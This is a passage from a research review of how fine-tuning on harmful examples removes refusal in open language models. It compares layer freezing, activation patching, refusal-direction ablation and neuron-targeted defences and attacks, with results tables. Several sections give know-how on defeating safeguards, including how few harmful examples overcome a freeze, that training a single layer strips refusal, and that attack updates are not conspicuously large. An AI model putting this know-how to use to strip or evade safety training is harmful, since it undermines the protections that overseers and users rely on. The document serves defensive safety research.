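Freezing protects refusal against only a small number of harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, five were enough to remove refusal without the freeze. With the freeze, refusal held at ten examples but had collapsed at 25. Someone trying to remove refusal would therefore need little extra data.

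This sharp threshold also makes it harder to say why freezing the located layers worked better. Suppose refusal collapses once training has changed the model by a certain amount, and each example changes it half as much when the upper layers are trained as when the lower ones are. Near the threshold, freezing the lower layers would then seem to protect refusal very well and freezing the upper layers not at all, even if the lower layers had no special role in refusal and were simply easier to train. Measuring how well each partly frozen model learns a task unrelated to harm would help test this.

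### A few harmful examples in ordinary data

Lee and colleagues made such a measurement in their most realistic test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a hundred examples, of which 5, 15 or 35% were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions with answers. The rates below are shares of the answers to harmful test requests.

| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, matched freeze | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
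|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.08–0.16 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.42–0.66 |
| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.64–0.86 |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most of the refusal and kept unsafe answers to 8 to 16%, compared with 4 to 5% in the original model. The two scores agree here, unlike at a hundred harmful examples. The frozen model refused none of the harmless test requests, so it was not simply refusing everything.

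It also learned the ordinary task. Lee and colleagues measured this by the probability that the model gave to correct answers it had not seen in training, expressed as an average negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the correct answer. Lower is better. The original model scored 1.94, the unfrozen model 1.44 to 1.53 and the frozen model 1.52 to 1.56. A fall of 0.4 means that the model gives each correct token about 1.5 times the probability it did before, so the freeze cost the customer little.

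The matched freeze scored 1.35 to 1.37, better than either. Training the lower layers alone thus taught the task better than training the upper layers alone, which somewhat supports the idea that the lower layers are easier to train in general. But the gap in refusal is much larger than the gap in task learning, so ease of training would explain the whole refusal gap only if refusal has a very sharp threshold.

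When 15% of the examples were harmful, refusal fell to 8 to 14%, although the model learned the task just as well. Ten more harmful examples in every hundred were enough to make the freeze fail. A customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident will probably stay below that level, and a provider that screens the data could use the freeze as a backup for the few it misses. But a customer who wants to remove refusal can add more harmful examples, so Lee and colleagues recommend the freeze only for accidental contamination.

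Their test does not show whether the outcome depends on the number of harmful examples or on their share of the data. In a dataset of a hundred examples, 5% is five examples, but in a dataset of 10,000, 1% is already a hundred, the number at which the freeze failed when all the data was harmful. The ordinary examples might dilute the effect, but it is unclear by how much.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the number of harmful examples alone does not determine the damage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a thousand examples, of which a hundred were harmful and the rest were film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. When they used no defence, Llama Guard rated 11.4% of the model's answers to harmful requests unsafe. In the mixed test above, five harmful examples in a hundred made 78 to 94% of answers unsafe. The two studies used different ordinary tasks, training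 settings and test requests, so the gap cannot be attributed to dilution alone.

When the fine-tuning data contains no deliberately harmful examples, freezing can help without fully preserving safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task while freezing the weights most relevant to safety. They then tested it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average harm score was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4 with 30% and 18.4 with 50%. Freezing worked better here than a similar freeze did for Wei and colleagues, but there was no random freeze of the same size for comparison, so the result does not show that the choice of weights mattered.

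### How far the results extend

Lee and colleagues tested freezing only against simple attacks, in which the attacker knows which layers are frozen but uses that knowledge only to train the others. Every attack took its harmful examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection and trained the model to predict the next token of the answer. The models had at most 14 billion weights, each run used at most a hundred harmful examples, and the mixed-data test covered only Llama-3.1-8B.

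In the models tested, freezing failed to preserve refusal after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples. Testing more kinds of attack could not change that result, though larger models might behave differently. The finding that freezing works with fewer examples is less certain, because other harmful data might remove refusal with just as few.

The effect of a given number of harmful examples can vary widely between experiments. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten synthetic harmful examples, and the model still refused 25 to 31% of harmful requests. In Lee and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on five examples from PKU-SafeRLHF reduced the refusal rate to 5% or less. A rule such as "the freeze is safe up to ten examples" would therefore not carry over from one dataset to another.

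The same problem affects comparisons between defences. Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data, kept unsafe answers below 2% in every test that Zhang and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B with sentiment data. *Safety Anchor* reports an average harm score of 52.5 for Lisa. Undefended models averaged 11.5 in the first study and 70.7 in the second, so the attack was much weaker in the first. In *Safety Anchor*, defences that constrain the weights also got worse as the share of harmful data rose, as Lee and colleagues found for freezing.

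Asif and Amiri also tested a kind of fine-tuning that freezes every original weight and trains small added modules that edit the residual stream between layers. Ten harmful examples still weakened refusal, because the edits changed the inputs to the frozen layers. When Asif and Amiri penalised edits along the directions associated with refusal, Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing at least 98% of harmful requests, but its accuracy on school mathematics was 67%, compared with 76% after training with ordinary adapters. The original weights were frozen with or without the penalty, so in this case the limit on how the internal states could change preserved refusal.

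## Where does the change go when the located layers are frozen?

Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest on a hundred harmful examples. The model then refused almost nothing, so the change that removed refusal must be in the higher layers. To find it, they ran the patching test again on partly frozen models.

### Moving the boundary upward

They froze five ranges of layers in turn, each starting at the first layer, and trained each version three times. The transition depth is the depth at which patching first restores at least half of the recoverable refusal. The table compares it with its lowest possible value.

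| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 | 0 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 | 6 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 | 12 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 | 18 |
| 0–23 | 29 to 30 | 24 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above | 28 |

Part of this pattern follows from the setup. Frozen layers are identical in the original and the fine-tuned model, so both compute the same state there from the same text, and copying that state from one model to the other changes nothing. If refusal has disappeared, the transition must be above the frozen layers. Freezing layers 0 to 17 therefore rules out a transition at layer 15.

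But freezing only forces the transition up to layer 18, and the transition moved to 27 or 28. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored hardly any refusal, although training could have changed all of those layers. A patch at layer 24 gives the layers above it the same state they would have received in the original model, and the model still did not refuse. The changes in layers 25 to 31 were therefore enough on their own to remove refusal.

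When no layers were frozen, by contrast, the retrained upper layers produced refusals again once they received a sound state at layer 15. So freezing affected both which layers could learn and what the upper layers learned.

The transition stayed at or near layer 15 as long as that layer could change, and moved almost to the top of the network once it was frozen. This also doesn't fit the idea that training spreads the damage evenly over the trainable layers. With nothing frozen, the transition comes halfway up the network, so an even spread would put it halfway up the trainable layers, at layer 18 with layers 0 to 5 frozen and at layer 24 with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The observed transition was at layer 15 in the first case and at layer 27 or 28 in the second.

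The choice of threshold makes little difference. With a quarter or three quarters instead of one half, the transition was still at 15 when layers 0 to 5 were frozen and at 27 or 28 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen.

### A smaller jump in the other models

Lee and colleagues tested one boundary in each of the other five models.

| Model | Frozen layers | Transition, nothing frozen | Transition, layers frozen |
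|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 |

In all of them, patching at the first trainable layer restored well under half of the recoverable refusal, so the damage did not simply move into the next layer up. But in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B it moved only two layers past the boundary, and one OLMo-2-7B run had its transition at layer 18 even without a freeze. The damage moved far past the boundary only in Llama-3.1-8B and, less clearly, in Qwen2.5-14B.

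Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same base model, so neither architecture nor pretraining can explain why one transition lay two layers above the boundary and the other about ten. The models differ in their later training, and their boundaries are two layers apart. Moving the boundary in Tulu-3-8B as well would show whether its transition ever makes the same jump.

### Patching in the other direction

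Copying the original model's state into the damaged model shows where that state is enough to restore refusal. Lee and colleagues also ran the reverse test, copying the state of a partly frozen, damaged model into the original to see where this stopped the original from refusing.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the original model refused 93 to 95% of requests without patching. Copying in the damaged state at layer 12, inside the frozen region, made no difference, as expected. Copying it in at layers 28, 30 and 31 reduced refusal to zero.

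Copying in any other model's state might disrupt a refusal at that depth, so they repeated the test with a model fine-tuned on harmless data, using the same adapter size and training schedule. The refusal rate was 70 to 85% when they copied in that model's state at the same three layers. Some of the drop therefore comes from copying in any fine-tuned model's state, but most of it is specific to the harmful training.

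This confirms that the damage in Llama-3.1-8B is complete by layer 28, but it can't show where the damage starts, because the test included no layer between 12 and 28. Tests on two other models locate the change more precisely. In Tulu-3-8B, refusal was 88 to 90% when the damaged state entered at layer 16, 28 to 47% at layer 17 and 12 to 25% at layer 18. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from at least 97% at layer 17 to between 10 and 35% at layer 19. In both models, refusal falls over the same few layers where the first test had restored it.

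The two directions can give different results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, told Qwen2.5-7B either to answer a two-choice question or to withhold the answer, then swapped states between the two runs. Copying the answering state into a single token position released the withheld answer, but the reverse copy did not produce a refusal. Copying three positions instead of one raised explicit refusals from 0 to 84%. Lee and colleagues avoid this particular problem by overwriting the state at every position, including each new token of the answer. Still, the asymmetry is a reason to run both tests before naming a location.

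### Less change overall, but more in each matrix

The updates that removed refusal from the partly frozen models were smaller in total than the update with nothing frozen. When only the top four layers of Llama-3.1-8B could change, the whole update had 0.55 times the length of the unrestricted one. Each trainable matrix, however, changed 1.57 times as much. The two figures fit together, because the length of an update grows with the square root of the number of matrices in it:

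$$1.57 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{32}} \approx 0.55.$$

If each matrix had changed only as much as before, the total would have been 0.35. Training changed the remaining layers more, which partly compensated for the frozen ones, but full compensation was not necessary. A provider could not have detected this attack by looking for an unusually large update.

The depth at which an update is largest does not show where the damage is. When the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 100, the bulk of the update moved to deeper layers in all four models where Lee and colleagues measured it, but the average transition depth stayed the same.

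### Three explanations

Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. They took the idea from earlier work, which Cao and colleagues summarise as showing that preference training teaches a model to bypass its toxic directions without removing them. Li, Su and colleagues suggest "functional compensation", in which other neurons take over when the located region is frozen. A third possibility is that the early layers still detect the harmful request and prepare a refusal, but the late layers override it.

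Language models have backup components that make up some of the loss when researchers switch off an attention head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this repair to the final MLP, where in one example a thousand neurons accounted for about half of the adjustment. Some of this effect may only look like repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), certain components already counteract others in the intact model. When the component they oppose is removed, they counteract less, which reduces the loss even though nothing has taken over the removed component's function.

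However, compensation predicts the wrong outcome for the freezing experiments. If other neurons had taken over refusing, refusal should have survived, but it disappeared. Compensation fits these results only if the other neurons took over producing harmful answers, which is hardly different from a new pathway. It better explains why different datasets lead to different safety regions, the finding Li, Su and colleagues proposed it to explain.

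A new pathway and a late override both leave the frozen layers working as before, so showing that those layers are intact cannot distinguish the two. The patch at layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence. It replaced the entire state at every token with the original model's, including anything a new pathway had written in layers 18 to 24, but refusal did not return. Whatever removes refusal must therefore be able to work from the original model's state at layer 24. This favours a late override, or a new pathway so short and late that it hardly differs from one.

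Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, refuse again when their upper layers receive an undamaged hidden state only two layers above the boundary. The important damage is therefore in the first trainable layers, not near the top, and a late override does not describe these models well.

Two studies that fine-tuned models on harmless data without freezing any layers also suggest that the change occurs in the later part of the network. Guo, Chen and colleagues measured sharpness, which is roughly how strongly small weight changes affect the model's safety behaviour. Fine-tuning preserved the internal representation of safety but concentrated sharpness in the late MLPs. They interpret this as a sign that the step from recognising harm to refusing had broken. They also found that refusal weakened to a similar degree whether the examples were chosen at random or for having the most or the least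 conflict with safety.

Cao and colleagues' probes kept working at the last token of the request but did worse at the last token before the answer. At that second position, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The two groups began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way up the network, depending on the model.

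Some of this loss is unrelated to safety. A probe for long versus short requests also lost separation at that token, keeping 58% of it in the models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. But the harm probe's separation tracked refusal much more closely. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the change at this token causes the weaker refusal or only accompanies it.

### Where the model last writes the refusal direction

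The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones, measured near the end of the prompt. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 13 chat models that adding this vector induces refusal and that ablating it (removing the state's component along it) suppresses refusal.

If the decision to refuse is complete by the transition depth, the model should stop writing to this direction at or below that depth. Lee and colleagues tested this in four original models and found no such pattern. The last layer that wrote to the direction was below the transition depth in two models and above it in the other two, and the rank correlation between the two depths was zero.

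Freezing may fail to preserve refusal for different reasons in different models. If layers above the frozen ones also write to the refusal direction, fine-tuning can damage that part of the original mechanism without creating a bypass. If the writing is finished by the last frozen layer, later layers must cancel the signal or stop responding to it.

In all four models, removing the direction at the final layer alone was enough to eliminate refusal, so the signal was still vulnerable there. A fine-tuned layer anywhere above the frozen ones could do much the same by adding a vector that points the opposite way, as layer 4 did in the four-layer example. Harmful fine-tuning changed the weights 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along this direction as along a random one, but this alone doesn't show that it cancelled the signal. Measuring the direction at each layer of the partly frozen models would show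 whether the signal fades in the late layers or persists there without effect.

### Does spreading refusal out make it more robust?

Another reason refusal is so easy to remove, according to Wei and colleagues, is that it depends on a small share of the weights. If they are right, spreading refusal over more of the network should make it harder to remove. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried this in *Addition by Subtraction* on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

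They first identified the MLP neurons on which refusal seemed to depend most. Then they trained the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers while switching those neurons off a few at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had to refuse without any of them. Finally, they switched the neurons back on, so the finished model had both the old mechanism and whatever had developed to replace it.

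They tested the models against three methods of removing refusal. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike find and disable safety-related neurons, and the third ablates the refusal direction. Scores range from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a harmful answer that is fully useful). Each cell gives the ordinary model's score, then the retrained model's.

| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction ablated |
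|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

TwinBreak searched again for safety neurons in each retrained model, so the improvement doesn't depend on the attacker disabling the old ones. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let it disable three times as many neurons, the scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The retrained models also refused no more than 4% of harmless requests that look harmful.

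Some of the improvement comes from the extra safety training rather than from spreading refusal out. On Gemma-2-2B, the same training with no neurons switched off lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52. Training with random neurons switched off lowered it to 0.50, and training with the safety neurons switched off lowered it to 0.23. Choosing the safety neurons therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain. This control covers only one model and one attack, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes to the resistance against the other two attacks. The retrained models also resisted jailbreak prompts better, which suggests that refusal became stronger in general.

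The experiment supports the view that concentration makes refusal easy to *remove*, whether by disabling neurons or by ablating a direction. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test fine-tuning, which they explicitly exclude from the attacks they consider, and they did not directly measure how widely refusal had spread. A mechanism with many sources may be no harder to override if all of them act through the same last few layers.

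*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning damaged the safety representations of guard models, which check text for harmful content, more severely than earlier work had found in general-purpose models. It attributes this to the guard models' more concentrated representations. But guard models differ from chat models in many other ways, including what they are trained to do. A cleaner test would fine-tune Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models on harmful examples, alongside versions trained with random neurons switched off.

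### What relocation refutes

Freezing the layers up to the transition depth had already failed to defend the model against fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples. Whether the change moving to other layers also refutes the localisation depends on what the patching test had located.

The best argument for keeping the localisation is that the test correctly described the model it was run on. In the model with nothing frozen, an undamaged state at layer 15 restored refusal. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left the result unchanged in all three runs, so it is not an accident of one training run. The partly frozen model is a different damaged model, so finding its damage elsewhere does not contradict the first result.

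The best argument against using the transition depth to locate refusal is that the location should not depend on how someone later damages the model. All the partly frozen versions started from the same original, yet the measured depth ranged from 15 to 30 or more. It also varied with the number of harmful examples and did not match the last layer that writes the refusal direction. On this view, the transition depth is a property of the fine-tuning run and gives little information about the model's own mechanism.

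The second argument is stronger if someone reads the transition depth as refusal's location, and Lee and colleagues' evidence gives little support for that reading. Refusal could still have a location, because the same relocation would occur if late layers overrode a mechanism confined to a few early ones.

Li, Yao and colleagues located their safety layers in undamaged models, so those layers need separate consideration. Their published range for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, ends at layer 12. In Llama-3.1-8B with nothing frozen, restoring the original state at layer 12 brought back almost no refusal. If the two models are alike in this respect, damage above the published range is enough to remove refusal, even when training is free to change every layer. Freezing the published range would then not protect refusal, even if those layers are where the model detects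 malicious requests.

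## What does fine-tuning only a few layers show?

In their most extreme freezes, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned only the bottom or top one, two or four layers of each model on a hundred harmful examples. Training the bottom four layers removed most of the refusal in all six models, and training the top four did so in five. Other researchers have instead trained refusal into a few layers or neurons. These experiments show that training many different parts of a model can change refusal, but they are much weaker evidence about which parts originally produced it.

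### The bottom four layers against the top four

The table shows the results for five of the models, as ranges over three runs. Before fine-tuning, these models refused at least 92% of harmful requests, and Llama Guard rated at most 5% of their answers unsafe.

| Model | Refusal, bottom four trained | Refusal, top four trained | Unsafe, bottom four trained | Unsafe, top four trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
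| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.77–0.95 | 0.03–0.28 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.05–0.14 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.50–0.84 | 0.04–0.12 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.01–0.03 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.16–0.30 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.60–0.74 | 0.00–0.02 |

Fine-tuning only the bottom layers or only the top layers also removed most of the refusal in the sixth model, Yi-1.5-9B, although the model still refused 32% of requests in one of the runs that trained the bottom four layers.

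Whether fine-tuning the bottom or top layers removes more refusal depends on the model. Fine-tuning the bottom layers removed far more in OLMo-2-13B, fine-tuning the top layers removed more in Qwen2.5-14B, and the other three models in the table showed little difference. Fine-tuning the bottom layers had the larger effect on harmfulness in all five models.

In Qwen2.5-14B, whether the top or bottom layers seem to matter more depends on whether one counts refusals or unsafe answers. With only its top four layers trained, the model refused almost nothing, yet Llama Guard rated at most 2% of its answers unsafe. With only the bottom four trained, it refused more often but gave unsafe answers to most requests.

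The answers that neither refuse nor help could be warnings, like those from the models whose located layers were frozen, or they could be garbled. Either way, training the top layers often removed the recognisable refusal without producing the harmful content an attacker would want.

### Training a single layer

Lee and colleagues went on to leave only one layer trainable, either the first or the last.

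| Model | Refusal, first layer trained | Refusal, last layer trained | Unsafe, first layer trained | Unsafe, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.20–0.28 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.39–0.56 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.00–0.22 | 0.06–0.11 | 0.69–0.97 | 0.29–0.59 |
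| OLMo-2-7B | 0.11–0.70 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.18–0.55 | 0.03–0.05 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.58–0.96 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.01–0.24 | 0.00 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, training either the first or the last layer alone removed nearly all refusal. If removing refusal by training one layer showed that refusal was located there, these results would place it at both ends of the network.

The two OLMo models behaved differently, keeping 66 to 96% of their refusals when only the last layer could change and 33 to 78% when the last two could. OLMo-2-13B with only its last layer trainable is the only frozen model in the study that gave no unsafe answers in any run.

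Two layers have enough weights to remove nearly all refusal in OLMo-2-13B, which refused only 1 to 3% of requests when the trainable pair was at the bottom. So the pair's position matters in this model, though the effect might reflect how much each layer can influence the answer more than where refusal is computed.

In Tulu-3-8B, Llama Guard rated 51 to 61% of answers unsafe when only the last layer was fine-tuned, but 8 to 20% when the last two were, even though refusal rates were close to zero in both cases. No simple account of where refusal is located explains why training an extra layer made the answers less harmful.

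### Why both ends of the network can work

A simplified calculation shows why training can succeed at a layer that had no part in refusal. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model's final scores favour the first word of a refusal over the first word of a compliant answer. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the residual stream leaving layer $l$. If fine-tuning changes the stream there by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the margin changes by approximately

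$$\Delta m \approx g_l \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad g_l = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(l)}}.$$

To lower the margin by $c$, the change needs a length of at least

$$\frac{c}{\lVert g_l \rVert}.$$

Fine-tuning any layer where $g_l$ isn't zero can therefore lower the margin. The size of $g_l$ measures how strongly a change to that layer affects the output, and it doesn't depend on how much the layer contributed to the margin in the original model.

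Changing either the first or the last layer can strongly affect whether a model refuses. The last layer is closest to the output, so it can directly favour a compliant opening, much as layer 4 learned to add −4 in the four-layer example. The first layer feeds every later one, so changing it can make the rest of the network process a harmful request as if it were an ordinary one.

This may also explain why training the bottom layers produced more harmful answers. Changing an early layer alters the input to all later layers, including those that help produce the content of the answer. A late change can suppress the opening of a refusal, but only after the earlier layers have processed the request as harmful. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

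The calculation covers one request and a small change, whereas fine-tuning has to find an update that works across many requests. But refusal is fairly easy to remove by fine-tuning, because the model can learn to comply with every request without distinguishing between them.

In their work on truthfulness, Wang and Veitch found a similar difference between where an edit can change a behavior and where that behavior is located. Editing any one of five attention heads was enough to make the model truthful, but probes could not read truthfulness well from any of them. Editing the heads that probes had picked out had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, but not on answers the model wrote itself.

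According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a successful edit at a located component does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether changing the behaviour requires editing that component, or whether it is the best place to edit. Lee and colleagues' results answer the second question for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Training only the first layer or only the last layer can remove refusal, so no particular layer has to change.

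### Training refusal into early layers and neurons

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) introduced layer-specific editing (LED), an early attempt to strengthen chosen layers against jailbreaks. The researchers removed layers from four models and tested them on 100 harmful prompts. The layers whose removal weakened refusal were mainly early ones, while several later layers contained what they call toxic information. LED edits the model so that the states in those later layers lead to safe refusals.

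The removal test favours early layers because removing one changes the input to every layer above it. Early layers could therefore seem important for almost any behaviour, including those unrelated to safety.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, worked with neurons, here single rows or columns of a weight matrix. For each neuron $N$ and harmful request $x$, they measured how much switching the neuron off changes the output $h(x)$ of its layer. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if the change reaches a threshold $\epsilon$ for every harmful request in the set:

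$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2 \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x.$$

These neurons made up less than 1% of the weights. In Llama-2-7b-chat, 77% of them were in the attention parts.

There is good evidence that refusal depends on these safety neurons. Switching them off in Llama-2-7b-chat, where they make up about 0.5% of the neurons, raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2% and lowered average accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised the attack success rate only to 6.0%. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the safety neurons from the first layer upwards, refusal had almost completely broken down after 10 layers in Llama 2 and Mistral and after 16 in Llama 3. When they started from the last layer, refusal broke down only after nearly all the safety neurons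 were off.

They then fine-tuned only the safety neurons on 50 examples of refusals to harmful questions, a method they call SN-Tune. They tested the models with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 93.5% to 3.0% in Vicuna-13B. The models' general abilities did not decline.

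SN-Tune strengthens refusal efficiently, but this result adds little evidence about where refusal is located. Zhao and colleagues compared safety neurons with random ones when switching neurons off, but not when training them, so it is unclear whether training a different 1% of the weights would have worked as well.

SN-Tune lowered the attack success rate from 98.8% to 5.3% in the base version of Llama 2, and from 100% to 13.5% in the base version of Llama 3. These models almost never refused before the training, so the chosen neurons cannot already have been producing refusals. If selective training can create refusal in a model that lacked it, success in an aligned model cannot show that the trained neurons were already responsible for refusal.

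Strengthening refusal does not seem to require training neurons in the attention parts. *NeST* (2026) strengthens refusal by training selected neurons in the feed-forward parts and freezing everything else. Zong and colleagues also found that copying feed-forward weights transferred more refusal than copying attention weights.

In their Llama-3.1-8B pair, Zong and colleagues copied five consecutive layers from the start, middle or end of the safety-trained model into its counterpart. Out of 90 harmful requests, the hybrid with the first five layers refused one, and the other two hybrids refused none. By contrast, SN-Tune gave a similar base model strong refusal by training less than 1% of its weights.

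The two studies differ in their data and methods, but their contrasting results make sense. Weights learned while training the whole network may work only with the rest of that network. When training can change only a few weights, their new values have to work with the rest of the network as it is. Copying weights is therefore a better test of what a group of layers contributes after ordinary safety training, while selective training shows what the group could be made to contribute.

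Zhao and colleagues found one way the choice of neurons seems to matter. Some safety neurons were also important for processing ordinary text from Wikipedia, so a second version of SN-Tune trained only the safety neurons that were not. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured how often the models answered plain harmful requests.

| Model | No safety tuning first | All safety neurons tuned first | Only unshared safety neurons tuned first |
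|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79% | 72% | 41% |

Training the unshared neurons gave more durable protection, perhaps because the mathematics training changed them less. This durability is better evidence than the immediate drop in harmful answers that the choice of neurons matters, although the two sets of neurons differ in size. But it suggests where newly added refusal is likely to survive, which may not be where the original refusal was.

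### Are the middle layers special?

Some recent work favours the middle layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, studied models trained to reason at length, which often lose some of that ability when further training teaches them to refuse. They fine-tuned a 48-layer model with 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals, placing adapters in only 16 layers at a time (5 to 20, 17 to 32 or 25 to 40).

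Placing adapters only in the middle window of layers gave the best balance between safety and reasoning. It matched placing them in all 48 layers on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and was slightly behind on programming. The early and late windows did noticeably worse.

This test is fairer than most because every window had the same number of layers and the same adapter size. But it covers one model, and the windows overlap, with the middle and late windows sharing eight of their 16 layers. None of the windows includes the first or last few layers, where Lee and colleagues found that training could remove refusal.

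The measure also combines two outcomes, learning refusal and preserving reasoning, so the middle layers could score best because training them does less damage to reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman connect their result to earlier findings that representations of harmfulness are most prominent in the middle layers. That is plausible, but the middle layers may simply be a good place to fine-tune, even for tasks unrelated to safety. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training only the layers between 20% and 80% of the way up the network improved results on school mathematics by 10.2% compared with training at full depth.

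There is also evidence for training other layers. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares training only the top layers with training only the bottom ones for alignment in general, and concludes that aligning the bottom layers is beneficial. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) finds the layers whose states most strongly predict the opening words of a compliant answer, and trains them to unlearn harmful answers. This reduced toxicity in the final layer. But those opening words may be predictable at a layer because of what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

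*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this problem. Like the first stage of the safety-layers method, it measures a gap $g(l)$ between harmful and harmless requests at each layer, but it selects layers by how much the gap grows from one layer to the next,

$$\Delta g(l) = g(l) - g(l-1),$$

and puts adapters only there. This is a better way to find where the separation emerges than looking for the layer where it is largest. Even so, a good result from training those layers would support localisation only if the same training worked less well elsewhere.

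### Learning what to do and when to do it

Different studies favour different layers, perhaps because they train different things. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared adapters in the early, middle and late parts of a network on five kinds of learning. One was a behavioural policy, a rule to respond in a certain way only when a condition holds. Refusal is a policy of this kind, although they did not test it.

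In Llama-3.1-8B, training the late layers taught the model to give the response slightly better than training the middle layers did (93.1% accuracy against about 88%). But the model also has to withhold the response when the condition doesn't hold, and training the middle layers taught this better (85.8% against about 64%). The middle layers had this advantage in all five model families tested.

This could reconcile some of the results on refusal. A model loses refusal if it stops giving one kind of response, whatever the request, and training the late layers could be enough for that. Useful refusal requires the model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, which may be easier to learn in the middle layers. If so, the best layers for adding refusal may differ from the best layers for removing it, and an aligned model may not compute refusal in either set.

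Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against reading their results as evidence of separate modules, because each layer transforms and reuses information from the others. Differences between models accounted for 34.2% of the variation in their results, compared with 25.0% for differences between tasks, so a pattern found in one model may not hold in another.

### Broad effects from one small adapter

A wide change in behaviour may not show that a local update has reached something central, because research on emergent misalignment has found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions.

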